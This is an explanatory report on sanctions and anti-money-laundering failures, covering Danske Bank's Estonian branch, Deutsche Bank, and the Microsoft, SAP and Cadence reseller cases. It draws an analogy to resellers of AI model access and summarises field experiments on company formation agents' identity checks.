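The Justice Department does not name the three US banks. Staff from the one it calls U.S. Bank 1 visited Estonia in September 2008. The branch's employees falsely told them that every customer had to attend a face-to-face meeting in Estonia and that the branch had no representative office in Moscow. They also admitted that when U.S. Bank 1 queried a customer, the branch would advise that customer to split its business among two or three companies to avoid detection by U.S. Bank 1's monitoring system.

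U.S. Bank 1 asked the branch to stop dividing customers' activity among companies. In a call that November, Danske executives said U.S. Bank 1 had misunderstood and that the practice made the activity more transparent. They also promised automated monitoring by the end of 2009, but the branch still had none in 2014.

In December 2011, U.S. Bank 1 asked Danske Bank's Estonian branch about a shell company that appeared to be dealing with parties under US sanctions. The branch's relationship manager named the owner but said there was nothing to add about affiliates, although the owner had three other accounts at the branch. Two months later, U.S. Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending it that company's payments. The company had closed its account, but its owner continued to bank at the branch through three other shell companies. U.S. Bank 1 handled $34 billion for the branch's non-resident customers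 between 2011 and 2013.

In the summer of 2013, U.S. Bank 1 decided to stop serving the branch, but it let Danske close the account voluntarily to keep their wider relationship. Danske then approached U.S. Bank 3, saying it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer banks. U.S. Bank 3 asked the branch to identify its high-risk customers, and the branch's head of anti-money laundering answered that it had none, although he had co-written a memo in 2012 about the controls the branch supposedly had for its many high-risk customers.

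Danske's head of compliance acknowledged in an internal email that the branch did not screen incoming payments against sanctions lists. He reasoned that U.S. Bank 3's own screening would stop what the branch missed. But U.S. Bank 3 was relying on the branch to know its customers.

In July 2014 another Danske compliance executive reassured U.S. Bank 3, which then cancelled a visit to Estonia. In May 2015 U.S. Bank 3 told Danske to stop sending it payments from shell companies. Danske did nothing for three months, then sent U.S. Bank 3 more of these payments, including some that U.S. Bank 2 no longer wanted to handle. In all, U.S. Bank 3 processed about $3.8 billion for the non-resident customers.

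### How much Deutsche Bank knew

The Justice Department treats the US banks as victims of fraud, but the New York regulator's findings about Deutsche Bank suggest that a correspondent bank could know a lot and still keep the account open.

Deutsche Bank opened the Estonian branch's account in October 2007 and gave it a risk score of eight out of ten. It raised the score to nine in November 2009 and to ten in September 2010. In November 2013 one of its senior compliance staff wrote in a draft memo that there was a "basis for closure", but apparently never sent the memo and argued two weeks later for keeping the account. Deutsche Bank kept it for almost two more years, believing it could control the risks and considering the branch important to its global relationship with Danske.

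By October 2015 Deutsche Bank had processed 1,638,844 transactions for the branch, worth more than $267 billion. At least $150 billion came from Russia and other former Soviet states. The $267 billion covers all the branch's customers, so it is not comparable with the Justice Department's $160 billion for non-residents. Deutsche Bank identified 340 of the transactions as suspicious, or about one in 4,800. That proportion is a poor guide to how many were criminal, because the branch was helping customers disguise their activity.

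The New York Department of Financial Services found that Deutsche Bank had not consistently maintained practical procedures for determining whether other foreign banks were using a client bank's account. Deutsche Bank also lacked specific enough criteria for when high risk scores or large numbers of suspicious transactions should lead it to close an account, so even the maximum score did not require anyone to act.

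Berthelsen (2020) reported in *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase* that JPMorgan had dropped all three clients at issue in the New York case: Danske, the bank FBME and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A client dropped by one bank can therefore move to another, which may not know why the first bank dropped it.

### Exposure and penalties

In 2007 Russia's central bank warned Danske that customers of its Estonian branch were paying for goods that never crossed a border, and Estonia's financial regulator criticised the branch's controls. But Danske's senior management didn't learn of the problem in detail until December 2013, when a senior employee of the branch began to report shell companies and false account documents.

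The whistleblower had found several British-registered customers that moved millions of dollars through the branch while reporting no income or holdings to Companies House, the UK's business registry. The registry is public, so a US bank that knew a company's name could have compared its payments with its filings without relying on Danske's answers.

Danske's internal auditors confirmed the main allegations within days. Executives then cancelled an outside investigation and wound the business down slowly, and about $40 billion more passed through the United States from 2014 to 2016. Danske did not tell the US banks or any government authority about the allegations until Denmark's regulator asked for information at the end of 2017. Danske published the results of an internal investigation in September 2018, and Estonia's regulator later ordered it to close the branch.

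In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.06 billion. Its crime was deceiving the US banks, rather than failing to know its customers. About $850 million of this was a credit for payments to other authorities, according to the Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. Those authorities included the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which reached a $413 million settlement with Danske for misleading investors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty, Agrees to Pay More Than $2 Billion* (2022).

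Deutsche Bank's penalties were much smaller. New York's $150 million penalty in 2020 also covered Deutsche Bank's dealings with FBME and Epstein. German prosecutors dropped a criminal investigation that October for lack of evidence, although the bank paid €13.5 million for filing suspicious activity reports late, according to the law firm Willkie (2020). The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* of July 2023 imposed $46.2 million specifically for failures involving the Estonian branch, or about 17 cents for every $1,000 that Deutsche Bank processed for the branch.

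### What the rules require a bank to know

Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counter-terrorism law, requires US banks to do due diligence on foreign banks that hold correspondent accounts with them. The US bank must consider the foreign bank's business, markets and record on money laundering, the purpose of the account, and the quality of supervision in the foreign bank's home country. It must also periodically review whether the account's activity is consistent with this information.

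FinCEN's *Fact Sheet for Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act Final Regulation* (2005) lists three groups of foreign banks that require closer checks: banks with offshore licences, banks in countries that do not cooperate with international anti-money-laundering principles, and banks in places that the Treasury has designated as a money laundering concern. A US bank must take reasonable steps to find out whether a bank in these groups provides nested accounts and, where appropriate, to identify the banks that use them.

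Danske's branch belonged to a Danish bank and operated in an EU country, so it does not appear to have met any of these criteria. For foreign banks outside the three groups, FFIEC says a US bank "may choose" to ask about nested accounts. It suggests looking for payments involving countries where the foreign bank has no known business, and for volumes far above expectations. It also says US rules impose no general duty to check a foreign bank's customers.

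The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering, takes the same view in its *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016). The correspondent bank should monitor the account and ask the foreign bank about any unusual payment. It can ask about the customer's owners, the source of the money and the reason for the payment, but it does not have to carry out due diligence on every customer of the foreign bank.

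FATF's main reason is that confusion over a supposed duty to "know your customer's customer" has contributed to banks dropping whole groups of clients, which can push payments into less regulated channels. There is also a practical problem, because a large correspondent bank typically serves thousands of other banks, and checking all their customers would repeat much of the work those banks already do.

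FATF sets conditions for nested accounts. The foreign bank should disclose them, payment messages should include every party, and the correspondent bank should have its own way of detecting nested accounts the foreign bank has hidden.

U.S. Bank 1 followed much of this approach. It visited the branch, questioned individual payments and took its concerns to Danske's senior management. The approach failed because the answers came from people whose business depended on the customers in question. A U.S. Bank 1 employee later changed the bank's procedures to require a foreign bank that dropped a suspicious company to confirm in writing that it had also dropped the owner. This closes one loophole, but U.S. Bank 1 still has to rely on the foreign bank's word.

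Section 311 of the same Act gives the US government stronger powers. The government can require US banks to identify the customers who use a foreign bank's correspondent account, or prohibit the account altogether, according to BankersOnline's *Difference between Sections 311 & 312 of USAPA*. On July 15, 2014, FinCEN named FBME, a Tanzanian bank with a branch in Cyprus, as a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed banning its US accounts.

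Deutsche Bank had processed more than $618 billion for FBME. In 2007 FBME refused to tell Deutsche Bank who owned one corporate customer, citing Cypriot confidentiality law, and Deutsche Bank kept the account. The US government later determined that the owner was a Russian businessman with links to a Syrian research facility that developed unconventional weapons. Within three days of FinCEN's announcement, Deutsche Bank decided to drop FBME, which it had rated high-risk for almost nine years.

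### The sender's name

A correspondent bank does not have to rely entirely on what a foreign bank chooses to tell it. FATF's Recommendation 16, often called the "travel rule", requires banks to collect details of a payment's sender and recipient and pass them along the payment chain, according to CGAP's *FATF's Revised Travel Rule*.

FATF (2025) standardised the information required for cross-border payments above $1,000 or €1,000 between individuals, which must include a name, address and date of birth. The revision also clarifies which institution must put this information into the payment message and ensure it stays unchanged. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the revision, and in June 2026 FATF (2026) was consulting on guidance for doing so.

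Staff at the French bank BNP Paribas evaded US sanctions by leaving the names of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba out of payment messages so that screening software in the United States would not flag the payments. The bank pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to pay about $8.97 billion.

A requirement to include the sender's name directly addresses what BNP Paribas did. It would help much less with Danske's shell companies, because a payment message can carry a company's correct name and still reveal nothing about its owner. The requirement works only if the first bank in the chain has checked its customer properly.

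### The cost to honest customers

A US bank that cannot see who is using a foreign bank's account can protect itself by closing the account. FATF calls it "de-risking" when banks cut off whole countries or classes of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it. FATF attributes the practice to several causes, including low profits, fear of penalties and the cost of compliance, so money laundering rules are only part of the explanation.

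In 2016 the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, reported that correspondent banks were cutting services to foreign banks whose business did not cover compliance costs. Its economists later found that the number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. The decline does not show how many closures resulted from customer checks, or how many customers lost access entirely.

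Banks that de-risk based on profit may also drop a small, careful bank because it generates too little income and keep a large, risky one because it is valuable. Deutsche Bank kept the Estonian branch as a client partly to protect its global business with Danske.

By early 2014 other large Western banks were withdrawing from the Baltic region. A Deutsche Bank relationship manager later defended the bank's decision to stay, arguing that people living under corrupt governments in former Soviet states had valid reasons to keep money abroad. Some of Danske's customers may well have had such reasons, but the branch had not checked its customers properly, so neither it nor Deutsche Bank could reliably tell them apart from the launderers.

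### From nested banks to AI resellers

The chain of payments through Danske corresponds fairly closely to the sale of AI models through intermediaries.

| Correspondent banking | Access to an AI model |
|---|---|
| US correspondent bank | Model provider |
| Foreign bank with a correspondent account | Reseller or maker of a wrapper |
| Further bank with a nested account | Second reseller that buys from the first |
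| Customer of the further bank | End user |
| Payment message | API request |

A model provider can verify a reseller's identity, screen its owners and find that its traffic looks normal, yet still serve an end user in a prohibited group. The provider can ask the reseller about its clients, but a reseller that earns much of its income from prohibited users has the same reason to lie as Danske's Estonian branch did. A relay is harder to question because its operator does not tell the provider that it is an intermediary.

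Danske's methods for keeping its customers would also work for a dishonest reseller of model access. The reseller could spread one client's use across several accounts after the provider asked questions, or restore a banned client's access under another company's name. If the provider ended the relationship, the reseller could take its clients to a competing provider without explaining why it had left the first one.

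The biggest difference is that an API request does not have to carry the end user's identity. A bank that removes a sender's name from a payment message breaks a rule, and the missing name may alert the next bank. The law usually does not require a wrapper to include its user's name in a request. Even if a provider required the name by contract, it would depend on the reseller to check it.

Danish and Estonian regulators could inspect Danske's branch, demand changes and eventually close it, though they took years to do so. An ordinary software reseller has no equivalent supervisor, and section 312 does not require model providers to investigate their resellers. Proposals to give AI providers similar duties would also have to settle who checks the resellers.

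The legal consequences differ too. Danske pleaded guilty under a law against defrauding financial institutions. A provider deceived by a reseller would have to rely on its contract or on more general fraud laws. If the hidden end user is on the SDN List, the provider may also have unknowingly broken sanctions law. If the user is an ordinary person in China, the reseller has generally broken only the provider's terms.

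A model provider has one advantage over a correspondent bank because it receives the full text of each request, which may reveal the user's language, employer or project. The bank sees names, amounts and perhaps a short reference. The provider can also compare requests across accounts to find a project that a reseller has split among several. U.S. Bank 1 could not easily link Danske's customers in this way, because it needed the branch to tell it which companies shared an owner.

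## Microsoft and SAP: software sold through resellers

Microsoft and the German business software company SAP sold software through resellers, but customers repeatedly connected to the companies' own servers to download, activate and update it. A correspondent bank, by contrast, may handle only one payment from a sender. Both software companies still served prohibited customers for years.

The law prohibited these sales regardless of the companies' own terms. Most of Microsoft's cases involved Russian companies blocked by OFAC or customers in Crimea, which is under embargo. SAP's cases involved the embargo on Iran.

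### How Microsoft sold software in Russia

OFAC (2023) describes how Microsoft sold software licences in Russia through authorised resellers called Licensing Solution Partners. Staff at the subsidiary Microsoft Russia worked with a reseller to find customers and negotiate bulk agreements with them. The reseller and the customer then settled the final price and signed their own supply contract. Another subsidiary, Microsoft Ireland, billed the reseller once a year, and the reseller billed the customer.

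The firm would then download the software, install it on its own computers and activate it with a product key. It would return later for updates and renewals. These steps relied at least partly on US servers, so a sale between two companies in Moscow could involve an export of American software and services.

| Stage | Who dealt with the end customer | What Microsoft could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Microsoft Russia and the partner | The customer's name, if staff in Russia passed it on |
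| Billing | The partner | What the partner owed |
| Download and activation | Microsoft's servers | The product key and the network address of the connection |
| Updates and renewals | Microsoft's servers | That the customer was still using the software |

OFAC does not say how much of this information the servers kept.

Between July 2012 and April 2019, Microsoft and its subsidiaries committed 1,339 apparent violations through this and similar sales models, involving $12,105,189.79 in sales and services. Of these, 1,252 fell under sanctions on Russia and Crimea, 54 on Cuba, 30 on Iran and three on Syria. More than 100 blocked parties benefited, including major Russian enterprises.

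In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC $2,980,265.86, half the base penalty for non-egregious violations that a company reports itself. The Commerce Department's BIS imposed a separate penalty of $624,013 over sales to two companies on its Entity List, but credited Microsoft with $276,382 because of the OFAC settlement (BIS, *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties*, 2023). Microsoft therefore owed $3,327,896.86 in all, or about 27 cents for every dollar of sales that OFAC counted.

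### Why Microsoft's screening missed them

In some volume-licensing programmes, resellers did not give Microsoft complete or accurate information about their end customers, and Microsoft did not get it elsewhere. In these cases, even a perfect copy of the SDN List would not have helped, because the screening software did not have the names it needed to check.

Even when Microsoft Ireland learned who the end customer was, its screening did not combine the names, addresses and tax numbers held in different Microsoft databases. For example, one database might list a company under a harmless trading name, while another lists the same tax number with the name of a blocked company. Neither record would necessarily raise an alert alone, but a system that joined them would find the match.

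The screening could miss customers on the SDN List even when they gave accurate names. Many customers in Russia and China entered their details in their own scripts, but the screening did not recognise listed names written in Cyrillic or Chinese. It also missed common spelling variations. Such variations arise easily; BIS spells the name of one Russian state agency Glavgosekspertiza, while Reuters spells it Glavgosexpertiza. The screening also missed companies that were blocked only through the 50 Percent Rule.

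Microsoft was slow to recheck existing customers when OFAC changed the SDN List, so a company could buy software lawfully, come under sanctions a year later and still receive updates.

Some employees also got around the checks. After OFAC blocked Stroygazmontazh, a Russian company in the oil and gas industry, in 2014, Microsoft's screening led it to reject one of Stroygazmontazh's subsidiaries. Some Microsoft Russia employees then arranged orders for the subsidiary under a pseudonym.

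The BIS case was similar. On seven occasions between December 2016 and December 2017, Microsoft Russia employees caused another Microsoft subsidiary to supply software to Glavgosekspertiza, which had worked on the bridge between Russia and Crimea, and United Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds warships for the Russian navy. BIS found that the employees ordered Glavgosekspertiza's licences in the names of parties not on the Entity List. The shipbuilder's licences were added to the agreements of unlisted affiliates.

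Microsoft attributed the violations to "screening failures and infractions of a few employees" in a statement to Export Compliance Daily (*Microsoft to Pay $3.3 Million to Settle Export Controls, Sanctions Violations*, 2023). Radical Compliance's *Microsoft Fined $3.3M on Sanctions* considers the screening failures worse, because they could cause violations even if every employee were honest. OFAC does not say how many of the 1,339 violations had each cause, so its findings don't show which did more damage.

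### Purchases in a public database

Russian state organisations must publish their purchases in a procurement database. In October 2017 Reuters searched it and found that state bodies and companies under sanctions had acquired more than 5,000 Microsoft products, worth about $1.03 million. According to the Reuters report, carried by Interaksyon as *Despite sanctions, Russian organizations acquire Microsoft software* (2017), third parties made all the sales, and Reuters found no evidence that Microsoft had sold directly to any of the buyers.

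Many of the purchases were made under a programme that required the user to give Microsoft a full name and address. People involved in the trade told Reuters that some buyers gave false details, such as an address outside Crimea, or registered the software to a parent or subsidiary. An employee of a Crimean shipyard said, "If we bought directly from Microsoft, there would be sanctions," but added that buying from Russian firms had caused no problems.

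Glavgosekspertiza bought 180 server licences in August 2017, nearly a year after it was added to the SDN List, according to CGTN's *Factbox*, which carried further details from Reuters. Anyone at Microsoft could have found the purchase by searching the database for Glavgosekspertiza, even if the order gave a different name. But the database did not cover private companies. Some buyers also used off-the-shelf packaged licences, which did not require the holder to register any details.

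Microsoft told Reuters that it had been looking into the matter "in recent weeks". The last of the seven occasions in the BIS case came about ten weeks after the Reuters article, and the violations in the OFAC case continued until April 2019. OFAC calls Microsoft's later review of its sales "self-initiated", but neither agency says whether the Reuters findings prompted it.

### The remedies OFAC credited

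Microsoft closed the blocked customers' accounts and deactivated their licence keys so they could no longer activate its software. It also changed its shutdown procedures so staff would cut off products and services when they discovered a sanctioned customer. A company that runs an AI model can cut off a customer more easily, because the customer has no installed copy and loses access at the next request.

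To learn more before a sale, Microsoft reduced the number of resellers in Russia and vetted those it kept. Its High Risk Deal Desk had to clear Russian service contracts. The desk examined the end customer and the structure of the deal to work out who would really benefit. Microsoft used this process until it suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022.

Microsoft's new screening system gathers data from an outside party's first contact with the company and screens it continuously, not only when there is a transaction, which addresses the late checks on existing customers. Microsoft also set up a team of investigators who together work in 16 foreign languages, including Russian and Chinese. They research possible matches using company documents, physical addresses and email addresses. The team has passed its findings to a commercial supplier of screening lists, so the supplier's other subscribers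 can benefit.

Microsoft fired or otherwise disciplined the Russian employees involved. Sales staff are still responsible for day-to-day compliance, but people outside sales and marketing test the controls every quarter and report to senior management. This independent testing matters because the employees who disguised customers were the people at Microsoft best placed to know who those customers were.

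OFAC credited Microsoft for adopting these measures but published no test of how many hidden customers they catch. A reseller that invents a plausible buyer could still get past the new system if nothing in Microsoft's records contradicts the story.

In the same release, OFAC advises companies that sell through resellers to have "sufficient visibility into end users" with whom they have a continuing relationship, including through services provided after the first sale. The advice sets a higher standard for software companies than US rules generally set for correspondent banks, but it is not a new regulation.

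### SAP's front companies and cloud users

SAP sells software directly and through independent resellers, which it calls SAP Partners. In April 2021 it settled with OFAC, BIS and the Department of Justice (DOJ) over the use of its products in Iran. DOJ (2021) counted 25,354 downloads of software, upgrades and patches by users in Iran between 2010 and 2017. SAP's own servers delivered 19,567 of them, and a US-based content delivery company working for SAP delivered the other 5,787.

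Partners in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia had sold the software to 14 front companies controlled from Iran but registered elsewhere. Users in Iran made 24,634 of the downloads through these companies. The remaining 720 came from 31 other customers, mostly multinationals with legitimate business elsewhere that also used SAP's products in Iran. SAP might have exposed the front companies by checking who owned them, but it could detect embargo breaches by legitimate multinationals only from the location of their downloads.

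BIS's *Order Relating to SAP SE* lists the payments and downloads for each front company, and the amount a company paid had little relation to how much it downloaded. One company paid about $35,000 and made 5,783 downloads, the most of any company and nearly a quarter of the total. Another paid about $2.3 million, almost half the money, and made 848. SAP would have missed the first company if it had saved its closest scrutiny for the largest contracts, and could have missed the second if it had looked only at download volumes.

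About 2,360 people in Iran also used cloud services run by American companies that SAP had bought since 2011. SAP knew from its checks before and after the purchases that these companies had weak sanctions controls or none. It let them keep operating separately and had a small US compliance team supervise them. According to OFAC (2021), the team had too few resources and too little authority, and some of the acquired companies resisted the team because they did not think sanctions compliance was necessary.

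OFAC counted only 190 apparent violations, worth $3,693,898, because it counted sales instead of downloads and covered a shorter period. They were 13 licence sales, 169 sales of maintenance and updates, and eight cloud subscriptions. A customer can make hundreds of downloads under one maintenance contract, so the number of violations is a poor measure of how much prohibited customers received.

SAP gave up $5.14 million to DOJ, equal to its gross revenue from the conduct, and paid BIS a $3.29 million penalty. OFAC set its own settlement at $2,132,174 but treated the other payments as covering it. SAP therefore paid about $8.4 million in total, or $1.64 for every dollar it earned from the downloads and cloud services.

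### Eleven years of warnings

SAP's internal auditors reported in 2006 that the company was not identifying which countries its downloads were going to, and that it risked breaking US sanctions. They recommended tools to check each user's location. Auditors found gaps again in 2007, 2010 and 2014, and the executive board learned of the problem in 2010. SAP did not start blocking downloads by location until July 2015. The content delivery company had been able to block them for many years but had done so only intermittently.

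SAP could have noticed a problem by comparing its sales and download records, even without knowing who owned the front companies. If a company registered in Turkey bought a licence and its downloads then went to Iran, the two records would not match. When SAP finally examined its network address data during its internal investigation, it confirmed that users in Iran had been downloading its software. Microsoft also had useful records that it had not combined, but SAP's auditors had told SAP where to look.

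SAP had other warnings besides network addresses. From 2011, whistleblowers alleged that partners were selling to front companies for Iranian businesses, but SAP did not properly investigate. Some partners advertised their Iranian connections on their own websites. In one instance, SAP staff travelled to Iran to secure sales, and DOJ found that senior leaders at SAP's Middle East subsidiary knew where the software was going. SAP did not inspect its partners on site until late 2017, and it then confirmed the allegations.

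BIS found that some front companies got around the July 2015 location block by making their users appear to be in a permitted country. Three of the 14 companies in its table made their first listed purchase after that month, and together they account for 828 downloads, a rough minimum for the number that got past the block. The real number is probably higher, since other front companies kept their maintenance contracts until 2017. BIS does not date the individual downloads, so it is impossible to say how many the block stopped or would have stopped if SAP had introduced it in 2006.

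Evidence from whistleblowers and partner websites remained useful after users began hiding their location, because it showed who was selling to whom. A provider that blocks IP addresses therefore also needs to investigate its resellers.

### Whether penalties of this size change behaviour

On the figures alone, Microsoft's penalty looks like a weak deterrent. An extra software licence costs little to supply, so a company that pays 27 cents for each dollar of prohibited sales could still profit, before the cost of investigating and repairing its controls. SAP lost more than it had earned, and it also spent over $27 million on better compliance. But following its auditors' advice in 2006 would have required at least some of that spending, so only part of it is a cost of having broken the rules.

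Damage to a company's reputation might add to the penalty. *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations* (Preble and Early) describes enforcement as a form of "naming and shaming" in which large, well-known companies have more to lose. *Sanctions, reputational losses and salience* (Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley, 2026) tested whether investors react to 74 OFAC announcements about listed financial companies. It compared each company's share returns with those predicted from the wider market's returns, and counted any fall in value beyond the penalty itself as a reputational loss.

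They found no such loss across the whole sample. The loss appeared only when the penalty was above the median and Americans had been searching for OFAC online at least as often as usual. In those cases it averaged 6.2 times the penalty, measured from nine trading days before the announcement to nine days after. That result is based on 22 financial companies. If it applied to Microsoft, a $3.3 million penalty would have cost shareholders roughly another $21 million, less than SAP spent on repairs.

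Berkowitz and colleagues also estimate that US financial companies spent an average of $11.1 million each on compliance in 2022, compared with an average OFAC penalty of $3.3 million for those it fined. This suggests companies fear more than the typical penalty. But the spending also covers rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, so it doesn't show how much OFAC's penalties achieve.

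One argument for leniency is that these violations are hard to find. Microsoft reviewed thousands of past transactions and hired more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers to read its correspondence. SAP gave investigators translated documents and made employees abroad available for interviews. OFAC would have struggled to do the same work from outside. In CNAS's *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019), the political scientist Bryan Early argues that rewarding companies for reporting themselves frees OFAC to pursue deliberate violators, and that large penalties for those violators make disclosure more attractive to other companies.

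Microsoft's case shows why the two policies depend on each other. Its base penalty was about $6 million, and under OFAC's formula it would have been roughly twice that if Microsoft had not reported the violations itself. A company that cared only about that discount would report itself if it thought the chance of discovery was above about 50 percent. But if OFAC had also judged the concealed violations egregious, the base penalty would have been the statutory maximum of $404.6 million. The threshold would then drop to about 1.5 percent (6 ÷ 404.6), so most of the incentive to report comes from the prospect of a rare, very large penalty.

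Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design software, did not report itself. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying a Chinese military university on the Entity List. DOJ's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes how employees in China, some of whom earned sales commissions, hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff. The university's staff downloaded software from Cadence's own portals. Prosecutors cited the failure to disclose as one reason for the outcome, along with the university's role in developing supercomputers for military and nuclear simulations, so disclosure alone does not explain the gap between Cadence's penalty and SAP's.

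Larger penalties also have drawbacks. Early and Peterson (2024), in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, argue that US enforcement has contributed to de-risking. A software supplier could respond to larger penalties by dropping honest resellers in a risky country along with the dishonest ones.

Leniency can also go too far. SAP reported itself to DOJ and OFAC in September 2017, 11 years after its auditors' first warning. DOJ concluded that SAP had wilfully broken the embargo but agreed not to prosecute. DOJ announced the agreement in *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*, in which a senior official said there was "a clear benefit to coming to the Department before they get caught."

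That benefit grew in March 2026, when DOJ adopted a single disclosure policy for corporate crime. Its National Security Division, which handles sanctions and export cases, had previously offered less leniency than other parts of the department, according to *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026). A company that disclosed violations could expect a non-prosecution agreement with obligations, like SAP's. The presumed outcome is now that DOJ declines to prosecute at all, according to *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control* (Abrams, 2026). The new policy gives companies a stronger reason to report violations, but it also makes it less risky for them to ignore an early warning and report years later.

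## Field experiments on who asks for identification

Enforcement cases leave out the customers nobody noticed and the firms nobody investigated. Researchers can avoid this problem by sending similar requests to thousands of firms and counting every answer. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman have done this several times since 2010, posing as clients who wanted anonymous companies or bank accounts.

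### Emails to 3,773 formation agents

Under FATF's standards, authorities must be able to trace a shell company to its beneficial owner. In practice, the only record of that person may be a passport copy held by the formation agent (the law firm, accountant or specialist business that set up the company). In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents ask for a passport copy.

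Researchers used web searches to find 3,773 company formation agents, nearly half of them in the United States, and sent 7,466 emails across 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their tax and keep their business confidential. In each email, they asked about the price and the identity documents required.

The researchers randomly varied the consultant's profile. The ordinary consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. The corruption-risk consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities.

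Two people coded each answer, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. An agent complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID, and partly if it asked for weaker identification. It failed to comply if it offered a company without asking for identification. The remaining agents refused or did not reply.

Of the agents that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, including 22 percent that asked for none at all. About half of the rest asked for certified documents, and the others refused the business.

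The study also calculates a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer must approach to be offered a company without identification. In the international sample, which included only a few US agents, 8.4 percent of all emails produced such an offer, so the count was about 12. If each email has an independent 8.4 percent chance, the chance of at least one offer is 65 percent after 12 emails and 93 percent after 30. A persistent customer can therefore succeed even when most agents offer nothing improper.

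### Riskier clients, warnings and extra payment

Some of the emails from ordinary consultants contained an extra sentence that mentioned FATF's identification rule, added a warning about penalties, or offered to pay more for confidentiality.

| Version of the email | Emails | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
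| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Mentions the rule | 391 | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| Mentions penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
| Offers extra payment | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

International guidelines call for closer scrutiny of riskier customers, but agents asked the corruption-risk consultant for certified documents less often than the ordinary one. Most of that difference came from agents that did not reply. Among those that did, 34 percent asked the ordinary consultant for certified documents and 33 percent asked the corruption-risk consultant. Agents were more wary of the terrorism-risk consultant, who would have needed about 18 approaches to get an anonymous company.

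Telling agents about the rule made almost no difference, which suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. Warning them about FATF penalties had no significant effect on offers without identification. But in a separate US sample, mentioning enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, reduced such offers from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails. Agents seem to have responded more to an authority that could punish them.

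Offering agents extra payment significantly reduced their requests for certified documents, but it did not increase their offers of service without any identification. The study's conclusion that a significant proportion of agents "can be bribed to flout international rules" therefore overstates the result.

### Strict laws and lax practice

Agents in developed countries were more willing to set up anonymous companies than agents in developing countries or tax havens. A customer would have to approach about 8 agents in developed countries to get an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. No agent in Jersey, the Bahamas or the Cayman Islands offered one. In the US sample, 41.5 percent of the agents that replied asked for no identification, and only 10 of 1,722 agents asked for certified documents.

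The United States did not license or regulate formation agents at the time. Many US agents therefore fell short of an international standard without necessarily breaking US law. Several countries that did regulate agents had near-perfect results. The researchers argue that rich countries lacked the will to enforce the standard, since poorer countries did enforce it. This comparison between countries is less reliable than the comparison between profiles, because regulation was not randomly assigned.

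*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared each jurisdiction's laws on financial secrecy and customer checks with its agents' answers. Jurisdictions with stricter laws tended to do better, but strictness accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation, so the existence of a rule does not show that intermediaries apply it. The United States was the most important outlier, with much weaker practice than its laws would suggest.

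The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their rules on company ownership. Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, while requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. Findley and colleagues conclude only tentatively that practice had not improved, because they searched for agents differently in the second round and the industry had changed.

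Public registers of beneficial owners were a major reform of the decade, but they did not require proof of identity, and the British one listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" living in "Heaven".

### Emails in sanctioned officials' names

These experiments tested a rule against anonymous ownership, while Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, tested compliance with sanctions lists. They wrote to formation agents under the names of six Russian officials, changing only the middle initial. The officials were sanctioned under Magnitsky laws, named after a Russian anti-corruption investigator who died in a Moscow prison in 2009. The first page of Google results for any of the names showed the connection.

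The first round ended in December 2020. In countries with Magnitsky laws, 4.2 percent of emails in the officials' names brought an offer without proper identification, compared with 4.1 percent of emails from ordinary clients. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the figures were 3.3 percent for the officials and 7.4 percent for ordinary clients, though the relevant laws had not changed.

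Agents in countries without these laws also became less willing to answer the officials, which suggests that the war mattered more than the laws. The drop was generally larger where the laws applied, so the laws probably had some effect once the war had drawn attention to Russian clients.

UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023) reports that the average number of emails a sanctioned official needed to get an anonymous company doubled from 14. The paper's own totals for companies and bank accounts in countries with Magnitsky laws imply a smaller rise, from about 24 emails to 30. Those figures are imprecise because they are based on only 10 and 19 offers.

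The client was not the listed official, which an agent might have discovered by checking documents but could not have known without asking for them.

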